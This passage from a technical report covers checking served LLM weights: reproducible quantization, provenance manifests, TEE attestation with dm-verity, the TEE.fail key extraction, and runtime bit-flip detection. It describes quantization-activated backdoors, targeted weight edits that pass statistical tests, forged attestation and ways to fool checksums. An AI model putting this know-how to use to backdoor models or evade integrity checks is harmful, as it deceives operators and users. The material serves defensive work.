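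The study then tried to reproduce eight real downloads from four repositories. Their publisher, bartowski, discloses the program version, the full-precision source and the importance matrix, which is more than most publishers disclose. The repositories were for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Qwen3.5, and the study used a 4-bit Q4_K_M file and an 8-bit Q8_0 file from each.

Using only what the model card disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight, the 8-bit file of the 7B model. Two things were missing for most of the others. One was the contraction setting. The other was the recipe. "Q4_K_M" names a standard mix of number formats, but for the Qwen3.5 models the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, so 75 to 100 tensors in each model differed from the standard mix. These choices are in the file's header, and the authors copied them from there. The results for the smallest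 Qwen3.5 model show why a rebuilder needs both:

| Build of the quantizer | Matching tensors (of 335), card only | Matching tensors, card plus recipe |
|---|---|---|
| arm64, default | 140 | 193 |
| arm64, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86, default or contraction off | 260 | 335 |

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, but only five matched on arm64. Two of the 8-bit files failed on arm64 because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different bytes with the same numerical value. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, all 23 published versions were reproduced on x86 with the recipe, and none without it.

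Only the 4-bit version of the 7B model failed in all six environments the authors tried, with never more than 170 of its 339 tensors matching. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the exact processor it is built on. The authors don't treat the failure as a sign of tampering, and nobody should, because without a record of the original environment, a failed rebuild can't show whether the publisher was dishonest or just used a different computer.

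For one further repository, the authors converted the original developer's checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file and reproduced the published file byte for byte, which extends the check back to the developer's own weights. When they recomputed an importance matrix using the same text and program version, none of the 186 entries matched. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the matrix itself and put its digest in the manifest, because naming the text isn't enough.

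"Bit for bit" here refers to the tensors. The comparison excluded the metadata because the quantizer records in it where the importance matrix was stored on the publisher's disk. The metadata also contains the chat template and tokenizer, so a rebuilder should compare those separately and exclude only the fields that record local file paths.

### Why a tolerance is weaker than an exact match

A verifier who can't recreate the environment might accept a file that is close enough to the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai measured how much room this gives an attacker. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Moving a 4-bit code by one step typically changed a weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about twenty times as much. Counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations therefore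 mostly separates honest differences from crude edits.

The count has a detection floor, the smallest share of edited weights that it reliably detects. For edits scattered at random, the floor was as low as 0.02% when the verifier knew which two builds had produced the files. It rose to about 0.2% when the verifier had to allow for five different pairs of builds. At that level, roughly two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights could be edited without reliable detection, and more if the verifier has to allow for more environments. A second test, for the largest single change, catches a handful of big edits that the count would miss.

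Random edits are also easier to detect than chosen ones. An attacker who edited only the weights where one step is smallest could hide changes to 0.43% of them, although each edit would have little effect on its own. The researchers then made a targeted edit, choosing small changes for their effect on the model's output. It passed all of their statistical tests and, on two of three test prompts, changed the model's next word to one they had picked. Because limiting the size of weight changes doesn't limit their effect, the study's protocol relies on exact matches, which fail after even the smallest of these edits because the digest changes.

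Recomputing only a random sample of blocks doesn't help much either. If an attacker altered 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7B model, a verifier would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

Some quantization methods run on GPUs, and the study didn't test whether their output can be reproduced exactly. If it can't, the conversion can run inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine whose hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The verifier then relies on the hardware maker instead of repeating the conversion.

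### Faithful conversions of malicious weights

Re-derivation checks only the conversion. If the source weights contain a backdoor, an honest conversion may carry it into the quantized file, and everyone who rebuilds the file will get a match. An attacker can also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presents what it describes as the first attack of this kind on GGUF. Liu and Tsai tried the published code on a small model and didn't get a working attack, so it may take some effort to carry out, but re-derivation would not detect it. A safety test on the full-precision model can also miss such behavior, so the operator should test the quantized file that it will serve.

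The same limit applies to anything else the quantizer supplies. A manifest records which importance matrix and recipe were used, but it doesn't show that they were sensible choices. A recipe that stores a few important layers at very low precision could damage a model even if the quantized file can be reproduced exactly.

### What the provenance formats require

Three existing formats could hold the record that a rebuilder needs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built. CycloneDX is a format for listing a product's components, and its ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials) extends the list to models and datasets. The third is *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It describes a chain of signed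 records from training data to model outputs.

| Needed for a rebuild | SLSA | CycloneDX ML-BOM | IETF draft, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | Has a place, but a complete list of inputs is only "best effort" | Not required | Has a field |
| Recipe | Required if the user sets it | Optional | Name of the method only |
| Calibration file | Same list as the source weights | Optional | No field |
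| Compiler and build settings | Optional if the build platform sets them | Optional | Digest of the quantizing program, without its settings |

SLSA comes closest in structure, and one of its stated purposes is to let others rebuild the software. But it mainly works by naming a build platform that the user already trusts. Recording the settings that the platform chooses is optional, and under the specification they don't need to be verified. This suits a quantizer who runs the conversion on a well-known hosted service, since users then rely on that service rather than on a stranger. It helps much less when someone quantizes at home, because users then have to trust that person's own computer. Liu and Tsai conclude that SLSA already has fields for everything a rebuild needs, but lacks quantization rules that make those fields mandatory.

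CycloneDX is better suited to an inventory. The example of a derived model in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes the parent's name, version and links to more documents, but no digest. A name and version can't show which bytes were converted. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) has an optional section for describing how a component was made, but states that the standard doesn't define ways to enforce accuracy or completeness.

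Sharif's draft is the only one of these with a record designed for quantization. The record links the digest of the quantized file to the digest and signature of the original, and gives the largest and average error for each layer. Sharif recommends that verifiers reject a model whose errors exceed a set limit. This limit is another tolerance, and it is looser than the study's because it applies to the difference between the quantized weights and the originals. It has to allow for ordinary rounding, which changes almost every weight. Weights prepared to turn malicious after quantization would also show normal errors, because the quantization itself is not tampered with. The draft is an individual's proposal without IETF endorsement. Sharif revised it in August 2026, but Liu and Tsai examined the revision and report that it still doesn't require the calibration file or a description of the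 build.

### A sample manifest for a quantized model and an adapter

The manifest below uses SLSA's field names in simplified form. The model, file names and shortened digests are invented. The manifest lists the compiler settings under external parameters because SLSA requires verifiers to check those parameters.

```yaml
subject:
  - example-70b-Q4_K_M.gguf          # sha256 9b41...
  - tensor-digests.txt               # sha256 c7e0..., one line per tensor
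buildType: GGUF conversion and quantization
externalParameters:
  converter: llama.cpp b10603
  quantizer: llama.cpp b10603
  format: Q4_K_M
  tensorFormats: recipe.txt
  processor: x86-64, baseline instructions
  compiler: gcc 15.2.0
  floatingPointContraction: off
resolvedDependencies:
  - Example Lab's signed manifest    # sha256 51d8...
  - example-70b-f16.gguf             # sha256 e20c...
  - recipe.txt                       # sha256 07fa...
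  - importance-matrix.gguf           # sha256 b83e...
  - tokenizer.json                   # sha256 4c19...
  - chat-template.txt                # sha256 d6a2...
builder: Example Quantizer, own workstation
```

The file of tensor digests lets a rebuilder compare the weights even if a local path in the metadata changes the digest of the whole model file. The list includes the 16-bit file, which is produced after conversion and before quantization, so that a rebuilder who gets a mismatch can tell which step caused it.

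An adapter needs a different record because training rarely gives identical bytes twice, so a verifier usually can't reproduce the adapter and has to rely on the signer's account of how it was made. The manifest can still specify which base model the adapter belongs to. It should list the base weights used in training separately from the versions the adapter has been tested on, because people often train an adapter on the full-precision model and then load it on a quantized one.

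```yaml
subject:
  - adapter-weights.safetensors      # sha256 2ea7...
  - adapter-config.json              # sha256 f550...
buildType: adapter training
externalParameters:
  rank: 16
  scale: 2.0
  changedMatrices: query and value, all layers
  testedOn:
    - example-70b-Q4_K_M.gguf        # sha256 9b41...
  loading: separate file, not merged
resolvedDependencies:
  - Example Lab's signed manifest    # sha256 51d8...
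  - training-data-list.txt           # sha256 8d3b...
  - training-code.tar                # sha256 a914...
builder: Example Company, training cluster
```

If an operator later merges the adapter into the base model, the merged model needs its own manifest. This manifest must list both sets of weights as inputs, the merging program, its numerical precision and, if there are several adapters, their order. Merging involves no training, so if the manifest also records the environment, a rebuilder can repeat the merge and compare digests.

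## Proving which weights a server has loaded

An operator who downloads our 140 GB model and successfully verifies its signature and every digest can still load altered weights. The serving software reads the files from disk later, and anyone who controls the disk can replace them in between. On a rented server, this includes the cloud company, whose hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine) supplies each virtual machine with its disk data. A malicious hypervisor can return the signed files during the check and different files during loading.

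A customer who uses the model over a network can't see the weights being checked or loaded. To avoid relying only on the operator's word, the customer needs evidence from a part of the server that the operator doesn't control. Hardware attestation gets this evidence from the processor.

### How a server attests to its software

The processor isolates a trusted execution environment from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so that the operating system and hypervisor outside can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine in this way. Each processor also has a private key that only it can access, as Edgeless Systems, a company that sells software for this hardware, explains in a white paper. A client can use that key to check a server as follows:

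1. The server measures its software at start-up. The processor hashes the first program it loads into protected memory, and each program hashes the next one before starting it. The resulting digests are called measurements.
2. The client sends a fresh random value. Without it, the operator could replay a report that it saved last month, before it changed the software.
3. The protected virtual machine creates a key pair for the connection and keeps the private half to itself. It hashes the public key together with the client's random value and asks the processor to include the result in a report.
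4. The processor signs the report, which also contains the measurements. On Intel machines an attestation key makes the signature, a second key belonging to that processor vouches for the attestation key, and a certificate from Intel vouches for the second key.
5. The client checks the signatures back to the manufacturer's root certificate, confirms that its random value went into the report, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
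6. The client encrypts its request so that only the holder of the attested connection key can read it. If it skipped this step, an operator could fetch a valid report from an honest machine and send the request to another one.

TDX keeps the start-up measurements in registers that software can extend but not reset. zkSecurity, a firm that audited dstack, an open-source toolkit for protected virtual machines, explains that three of these registers cover the boot process and a fourth is free for applications. To extend a register, the machine computes

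new value = HASH(old value ‖ digest of the new item)

A malicious program that starts late can add entries, but it can't remove the one that recorded its own start.

Comparing the measurements takes the most preparation, because a measurement is only a digest and the client must already know the correct value. If the operator publishes its source code and a reproducible build, outsiders can compute the value themselves. Cloud platforms often make this harder. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a network on this hardware, compares the large clouds. Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines, but not the source code, so outsiders can recognize the firmware but can't rebuild it. On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which then reports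 on the customer's operating system.

A client may also be unable to check some of the inputs to a virtual machine. The post describes an attack called BadAML, which uses the hardware descriptions that a hypervisor passes to a virtual machine at startup. These descriptions can contain code, which the virtual machine's kernel runs with access to all of the protected memory. According to the post, Google publishes no signed reference values for these descriptions, so a client has nothing to compare them with.

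### The GPU's own report

The processor's report covers the virtual machine, but most of a model's computation takes place on a GPU. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can run in a confidential mode and sign reports about their firmware and settings. Software in the protected virtual machine requests such a report, checks it, and sets up an encrypted link before sending any weights to the GPU. The client can also check the GPU's report, or rely on the processor's report to show that the virtual machine runs software that checks it.

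Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this protection slows one H100 serving a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, the server produced just under 3% fewer tokens per second. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer, and the wait for the first token was 9–16% longer. A 140 GB model doesn't fit on one H100, and the test didn't cover traffic between GPUs, so an operator of a larger model should measure the slowdown again. Cai and colleagues also point out that the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

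### Why start-up measurements miss the weights

Neither the processor's report nor the GPU's covers the weights by default. The serving software reads the 140 GB of weights from a disk or a network after the virtual machine has started and the processor has measured it, so an operator could swap the weights without changing any measurement.

Cocoon is a network that runs AI models on protected machines. According to its documentation, *TDX and Guest Images*, the measurements cover the start-up script and the worker's settings but leave out values that change often, including the addresses from which a server downloads its models. The documentation states that these values can't affect security or correctness. That is true only if the measured software checks each download against a digest that the measurements also cover.

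Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from protected virtual machines, uses this principle in an open-source tool called Modelwrap. The measurements cover the expected Merkle root of the weights and the code that enforces it, so a client can learn at start-up which weights the server will be able to read later.

Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges them in a fixed order, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result. It then packs them into a read-only disk image, builds a Merkle tree over the image and outputs the root. When Tinfoil starts a server, it includes this root in the Linux kernel's command line, the list of settings that the kernel receives when it boots. The measurements include the command line, so a different root produces a different report.

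The Linux kernel enforces this with dm-verity, which Android phones have used since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files. Whenever the serving software reads a block from the disk, dm-verity checks the block against the attested root, which requires no changes to the serving software. If the block doesn't match, the read fails. A hypervisor that swaps the files after the signature check can therefore stop the model from loading, but can't get altered weights into the model.

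With dm-verity, one root hash covers the whole disk image, whereas fs-verity protects single files. The hash therefore protects the tokenizer, configuration and chat template along with the weights, and adding a file would change it.

### What the check costs

The tree adds little storage. As with fs-verity, each of its 4,096-byte blocks holds 128 digests. The lowest level of the tree therefore takes 1/128 as much space as the data, the next level takes 1/128 of that, and so on:

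1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

This agrees with the figure of about 0.8% from Tinfoil's own benchmarks. Building the image is a one-time job that took Tinfoil about four minutes for a 183 GB model and thirteen and a half minutes for a 554 GB one.

Loading slows down much more. Tinfoil reports that reading all of a model's files for the first time from a fast solid-state disk takes about 80% longer with dm-verity. On a disk that delivers 7 GB per second, our model would load in about 36 seconds instead of 20. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux version to improve these reads by roughly 35%. All of these figures rely on the vendor's measurements, and only the storage figure is easy to confirm by calculation. This delay mainly affects server startup. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow down responses or detect later corruption.

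### What the root does not cover

The attested root limits what the server can read from one disk, but it doesn't stop the server from fetching other weights over the network. Someone therefore has to read the measured software and confirm that it loads the model only from the protected disk. The measurements also need to cover the launch settings, because serving programs can quantize a model while loading it. A customer who pays for 16-bit weights may then get 8-bit ones even though every block matches the root.

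Hugging Face's checksums come from the same site as the files, so whoever builds the image should also check the developer's signature, if there is one.

For an open model, anyone can rebuild the image and compare its root hash with the one in the attestation report. As with quantized files, most clients would rely on someone else's rebuild and compare only the 32-byte root hash.

### When the weights are private

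A company that keeps its weights secret can still attest to a Merkle root, but its customers can't recompute the root without the files. A customer who saves the root can later confirm that the server is still limited to the same files, and two customers can compare roots to see whether they get the same model. However, they can't tell which model it is, and they won't detect a quantized version if the company has served it since the first day, because the root will not have changed. When the root does change, customers can't tell whether the company corrected a typo in the chat template or replaced the weights.

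An auditor with access to the weights could fill part of this gap by computing the root and signing a statement that it belongs to a particular model. Customers would then rely on the auditor for the model's identity and on the hardware for everything after that.

The owner of the weights is in a better position because it knows the right root. If it runs the model on someone else's machines, it can encrypt the disk image and withhold the key until the server attests to the expected software. Tinfoil offers this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists its parts, including an encrypted model, a service that releases the keys, and the measurements. This gives the owner, but not the people who read the model's answers, a fresh check each time a server starts.

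### Public logs of server software

An operator could attest honestly and still give one customer a different version of the software from everyone else's. A public log makes that harder, because a client can refuse any server whose measurements aren't in it. A harmful version would then leave an entry that anyone could investigate.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers, relies on such a log. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the measurements of all code running on PCC in the log, which is append-only. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Apple committed to publishing the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available. A device may therefore send requests to servers running software that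 no outsider has inspected yet, but Apple can't remove the entry later without detection. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, inspect releases and run them with demonstration models.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute protects model weights against tampering in the same way as its code. But Apple's list of what it will publish consists of the operating system, applications and other executables, and doesn't mention weights, so outsiders can study the program that loads the model but have to trust Apple about the model itself.

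Users also have to trust Apple for the attestation. *PCC* (2024), a review of the design by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Better software can't remove this dependence because nothing can attest to the component at the root of the chain, as Opaque, another vendor in this field, explains. An audit can provide some evidence of a different kind. Ernst & Young examined *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which contains Apple's assertions about its controls over PCC provisioning from May 2025 to April 2026.

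In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for these servers too. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one vendor's leaked key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines in use. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines.

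Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. At launch, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design. Google left further transparency and attestation for later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system, including its transparency log and the matching of binaries against that log.

| Deployment | Can outsiders verify the software? | Can outsiders verify the weights? |
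|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil, open model | Yes, through attestation | Yes, by rebuilding the Merkle root |
| Tinfoil, private model | Yes, through attestation | Only that the root hasn't changed |
| Apple PCC, own hardware | Yes, against a public log | No, Apple doesn't list them among what it publishes |
| Apple PCC, Google Cloud | Apple promises to publish all binaries | No, the announcement covers software only |
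| Google Private AI Compute | Partly, with more promised at launch | No, Gemini's weights are secret |

### TEE.fail

All of this assumes that nobody can extract the processor's keys. In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted them with less than $1,000 of equipment. *TEE.fail* describes their interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

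The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who can't decrypt the memory can still recognize a value that has appeared before.

To sign a report, the processor picks a secret number k and computes with it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits it reads one entry from a table in memory. The researchers modified the operating system so that this table sat on the module they were watching, and forced the processor to fetch the entries from memory instead of its cache. They recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the processor filled the table. During signing they matched each read to an entry and so recovered k. With this type of signature, k reveals the private key d:

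d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. One signing operation was enough.

They extracted the key that Intel certifies, from a machine with Intel's highest trust status. They could use it to approve their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked, on any computer. An operator who did this could run a cheap model on an ordinary server and send each client a report with the measurements and Merkle root it expects. dm-verity wouldn't detect the substitution because it wouldn't be running.

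The GPU's report didn't prevent this either, because NVIDIA's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine (Goodin, 2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*). The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran a language-model application without any protection, and it passed NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's processors, they showed only that they could extract signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

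WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks earlier, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel says the product is not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update can fix the memory encryption in current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, along with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

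These exclusions are easy to miss. Goodin found more than a dozen organizations describing the technology in confusing or false terms, and quoted NVIDIA claiming protection against anyone with physical access to the servers.

### Where the server is

How much TEE.fail matters depends on who might cheat. A provider that owns its servers already has the physical access and operating system control that the attack requires, so its attestation is weak evidence that it has not cheated. A provider that rents machines from a large cloud company would have to get an interposer past that company's guards. The attack takes three minutes according to Goodin's article and about fifteen according to the Ritual engineer's post, so a brief visit by an insider might be enough.

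A standard attestation report doesn't contain the server's location. The Ritual engineer notes that anyone could start Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data center. Azure adds a signature showing that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud. Amazon's Nitro system also includes the operator's signature, but it doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

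Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs the identity of each processor it controls. The tools for it hadn't shipped when the engineer wrote. In another project, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm which provider controls a given machine. This is slow because they must check every processor separately.

Apple is unusual in including physical attackers in PCC's threat model. For the servers it builds itself, it takes high-resolution images of the components, seals each machine with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival. It also routes requests so that an attacker with one compromised server can't steer a chosen user to it. This routing protects a targeted user's privacy better than it protects the model's integrity, because anyone who reached that server could still get answers from altered weights.

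Chuang and colleagues suggest that clients accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. Each processor has its own key, so a report forged with a stolen key identifies the processor the key came from. The client would reject a report forged with a key from an attacker's own computer. It would still accept one forged with a key from a listed processor, so the method depends on the security of those buildings.

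## Detecting memory and arithmetic errors while the model runs

A server can read every block of our 140 GB model correctly from disk and still compute with wrong numbers an hour later. Three different faults can occur while the file on disk keeps its correct digest:

- **A changed weight.** Every later request uses the wrong value until someone reloads the model.
- **A changed cache entry.** As a model works through a text, it keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A wrong entry affects only the requests that read it.
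- **An arithmetic error.** The processor gets a wrong result from correct inputs. The weights are still right, and the next request may be fine.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used software to inject arithmetic and memory errors into three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. Without errors, the models solved an average of 42.4% of the problems in a programming test. One arithmetic error while the model read the prompt lowered this to 40.2%, and one flipped bit in a weight lowered it to 38.2%. The changed weight did more harm because it distorted every step of a long answer.

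### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Radiation, aging parts or manufacturing defects can flip bits. When the hardware doesn't detect the error, engineers call the result silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports from two companies. Google's Gemini training was disrupted this way about every one to two weeks, and Meta recorded six such disruptions in a 54-day run. Training on that scale uses thousands of processors, so a single server should have far fewer.

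An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that neighboring rows lose charge and their contents change. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction turned off. They got only eight flips across the four memory banks they attacked, but a single flip was enough to cut accuracy by 56% to 80% in all five image-recognition models they tried.

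One flipped bit can have a large effect because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has a sign bit, several exponent bits that set its scale, and fraction bits that set its exact value. In bfloat16, the format many language models use, flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves the number. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by less than 1%.

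The attacker in these experiments runs programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company divides a card among customers. A provider that doesn't share its GPUs is much less exposed. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on the high-bandwidth memory of the server GPUs that usually run large language models. It also found two cloud companies renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

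### What error-correcting memory misses

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra bits with the data. These workstation cards appear to keep one extra byte for every 16 bytes, which hold eight weights. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in each group. It can detect two but not repair them. With three or more, it may change the group to a wrong value and report no error.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ECC protects against a much stronger attack. With ECC off, the researchers attacked four banks on each of four card models. The average flip counts per bank add up to about 189,000, but only 387 groups contained two flips and two contained three. ECC would therefore have corrected more than 99% of the flips.

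The rest were enough for an attack. With ECC on, the researchers forced a double-bit error on an A6000 about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. The card took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, which kept using the bad data until then. The attack also produced triple-bit errors that ECC repaired wrongly. NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defense against Rowhammer, but these results show it isn't sufficient on such cards.

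Operators should still turn on ECC. It repairs nearly all errors, and the card counts the repairs, so a sudden rise in the count can warn of an attack or a failing chip. Some cloud customers can't enable it. The researchers rented three card models, and the provider offered no way to turn on ECC for any of them.

ECC also can't detect data that was already wrong when it arrived. The memory computes new extra bits at every write, so if a faulty processor writes a wrong product or an administrator overwrites a weight, the extra bits will match the wrong value.

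### Damage to a shared cache

Many requests to a service begin with the same operator instructions. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, computes the cache entries for those instructions once and shares them across those requests. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in these shared entries. They ran 2,400 trials, 150 for each of the 16 bit positions, and compared every response with the one from an undamaged cache. They had turned off random sampling, so any difference came from the flip.

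Flipping the lowest fraction bit changed 20% of the responses, and flipping the highest exponent bit changed 92%. At the highest exponent bit, most of the damaged output was repetitive nonsense that a simple filter could catch. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output almost always read normally. In one response, "Helium" became "Oxygen" in an otherwise fluent sentence.

The damage affected only requests that shared the damaged entry. In 240 further runs, the researchers sent 100 requests one after another through a damaged cache, and the outputs of the last requests were as likely to change as those of the first. An operator who watches average quality could easily miss this damage.

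Huang and colleagues found that faults in the cache were milder than faults in the weights. A flip in the cache lowered the three models' accuracy on a science quiz by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. This is compatible with Yamamoto and Matsuura's result, because Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers while Yamamoto and Matsuura counted any change in the text. A changed response may still be correct, but it isn't the one the model would have given without the fault.

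Yamamoto and Matsuura propose hashing each block of the cache when it is complete and again each time a new request is about to use it. If the digests differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. In their test, this caught all 120 flips, with no false alarms in 3,000 undamaged requests and no measurable slowdown.

That speed result comes from a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory, serving one request at a time. On an ordinary server, each block would have to be copied from the GPU to the CPU for hashing. A block holds 16 tokens and takes up 2.25 MiB for the 8-billion-weight model tested, so shared instructions of 10,000 tokens would mean copying about 1.4 GiB per request. Hashing on the GPU would avoid this copying and shorten the time between checking a block and reading it, when a bit flip would go unnoticed.

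The vLLM maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. They may well be right, since nobody has yet shown a physical attack that hits a chosen shared block. But accidental bit flips can still corrupt a shared block, and ECC is the only protection most servers have against them.

### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance can detect errors in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. It takes less computation than the alternative of doing every calculation twice. A digest can't detect arithmetic errors, because nobody knows the right result in advance.

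Let A hold the numbers computed so far for a request, with one row per token. B holds the weights of a layer, and the layer computes C = AB. Write **1**ᵀ for a row of ones, so that **1**ᵀC is the row of column sums of C. Since it makes no difference in which order we multiply three matrices together,

**1**ᵀC = **1**ᵀ(AB) = (**1**ᵀA)B

The column sums of the result therefore equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. The server can compute both and compare them. For example:

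- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], with column sums 62 and 72
- The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and [4, 6]B = [4·5 + 6·7, 4·6 + 6·8] = [62, 72]

Suppose the processor returns 58 instead of 50. The second column then adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the check fails, and the difference shows that the result is 8 too high. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes how a second sum, in which each entry is multiplied by its row number, can locate the error. For the second column, this sum should be 1·22 + 2·50 = 122, but the faulty result gives 1·22 + 2·58 = 138. Dividing the difference of 16 by the first difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in row 2, and the server can subtract 8 there without repeating the multiplication. This works if the column contains only one error.

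### When the weights themselves have changed

The column check doesn't detect a weight that changes before the multiplication starts. Suppose a bit flip turns the weight 8 into 9. The server now gets C = [[19, 24], [43, 54]], with column sums 62 and 78. The other side of the check uses the same changed weights, so [4, 6]B is also [62, 78] and the check passes.

To catch a changed weight, the server needs a sum that it computed while the weights were still right. Adding up each row of the original B gives 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums predicts the row sums of C:

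- Stored before the flip: A·[11, 15] = [41, 93], but the rows of C add up to 43 and 97. The check fails.
- Computed after the flip: the rows of B add up to 11 and 16, and A·[11, 16] = [43, 97]. The check passes.

An operator who uses such checks should therefore confirm that the software computes the weight sums once, from files that have just passed their digest check, and keeps them for as long as it serves the model. Software that recomputes the sums for each multiplication can detect arithmetic errors but not changed weights.

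Even stored sums are checksums, not cryptographic digests, so someone who can choose how to alter the weights can keep the sums unchanged. For example, if a row holds the weights 7 and 8, swapping them leaves its sum at 15, and the check passes although the layer now computes a different function.

### Why the check needs a tolerance

The example uses whole numbers, which a computer adds exactly, but models use floating-point numbers, and the computer rounds the result of most steps. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The two sides of the check add the same numbers in different orders, so they differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. The server has to accept any difference up to some tolerance.

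Setting the tolerance is difficult because the rounding error depends on the size of the matrices and the numbers in them. Gao and colleagues estimate the rounding error from the average, largest and smallest values in each row. Their tolerance caused no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting. For bfloat16, it was still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method.

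| Flipped exponent bit in a bfloat16 result | Share of flips caught |
|---|---|
| Highest four | 100% |
| Fifth highest | more than 99% |
| Sixth highest | 73–100% |
| Seventh highest | 36–70% |
| Lowest | 0–20% |

The ranges cover four distributions of input numbers. A flip in the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves a result, and the check missed at least four out of five of these. It misses more flips when the matrices are larger. For one distribution, the catch rate for the sixth-highest bit fell from 73% to zero when the matrices grew to 4,096 by 4,096. Flips in the fraction bits cause even smaller errors, but these aren't always harmless, since a flip in the lowest fraction bit of a cache entry changed a fifth of the responses.

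Comparing the sums earlier improves the check. GPUs usually add up products in 32-bit precision and round to 16 bits only at the end. Gao and colleagues calculate that a check before this final rounding can use a tolerance about a thousand times smaller, but adding it requires rewriting the multiplication program.

### Full checksums, selective checksums and norm bounds

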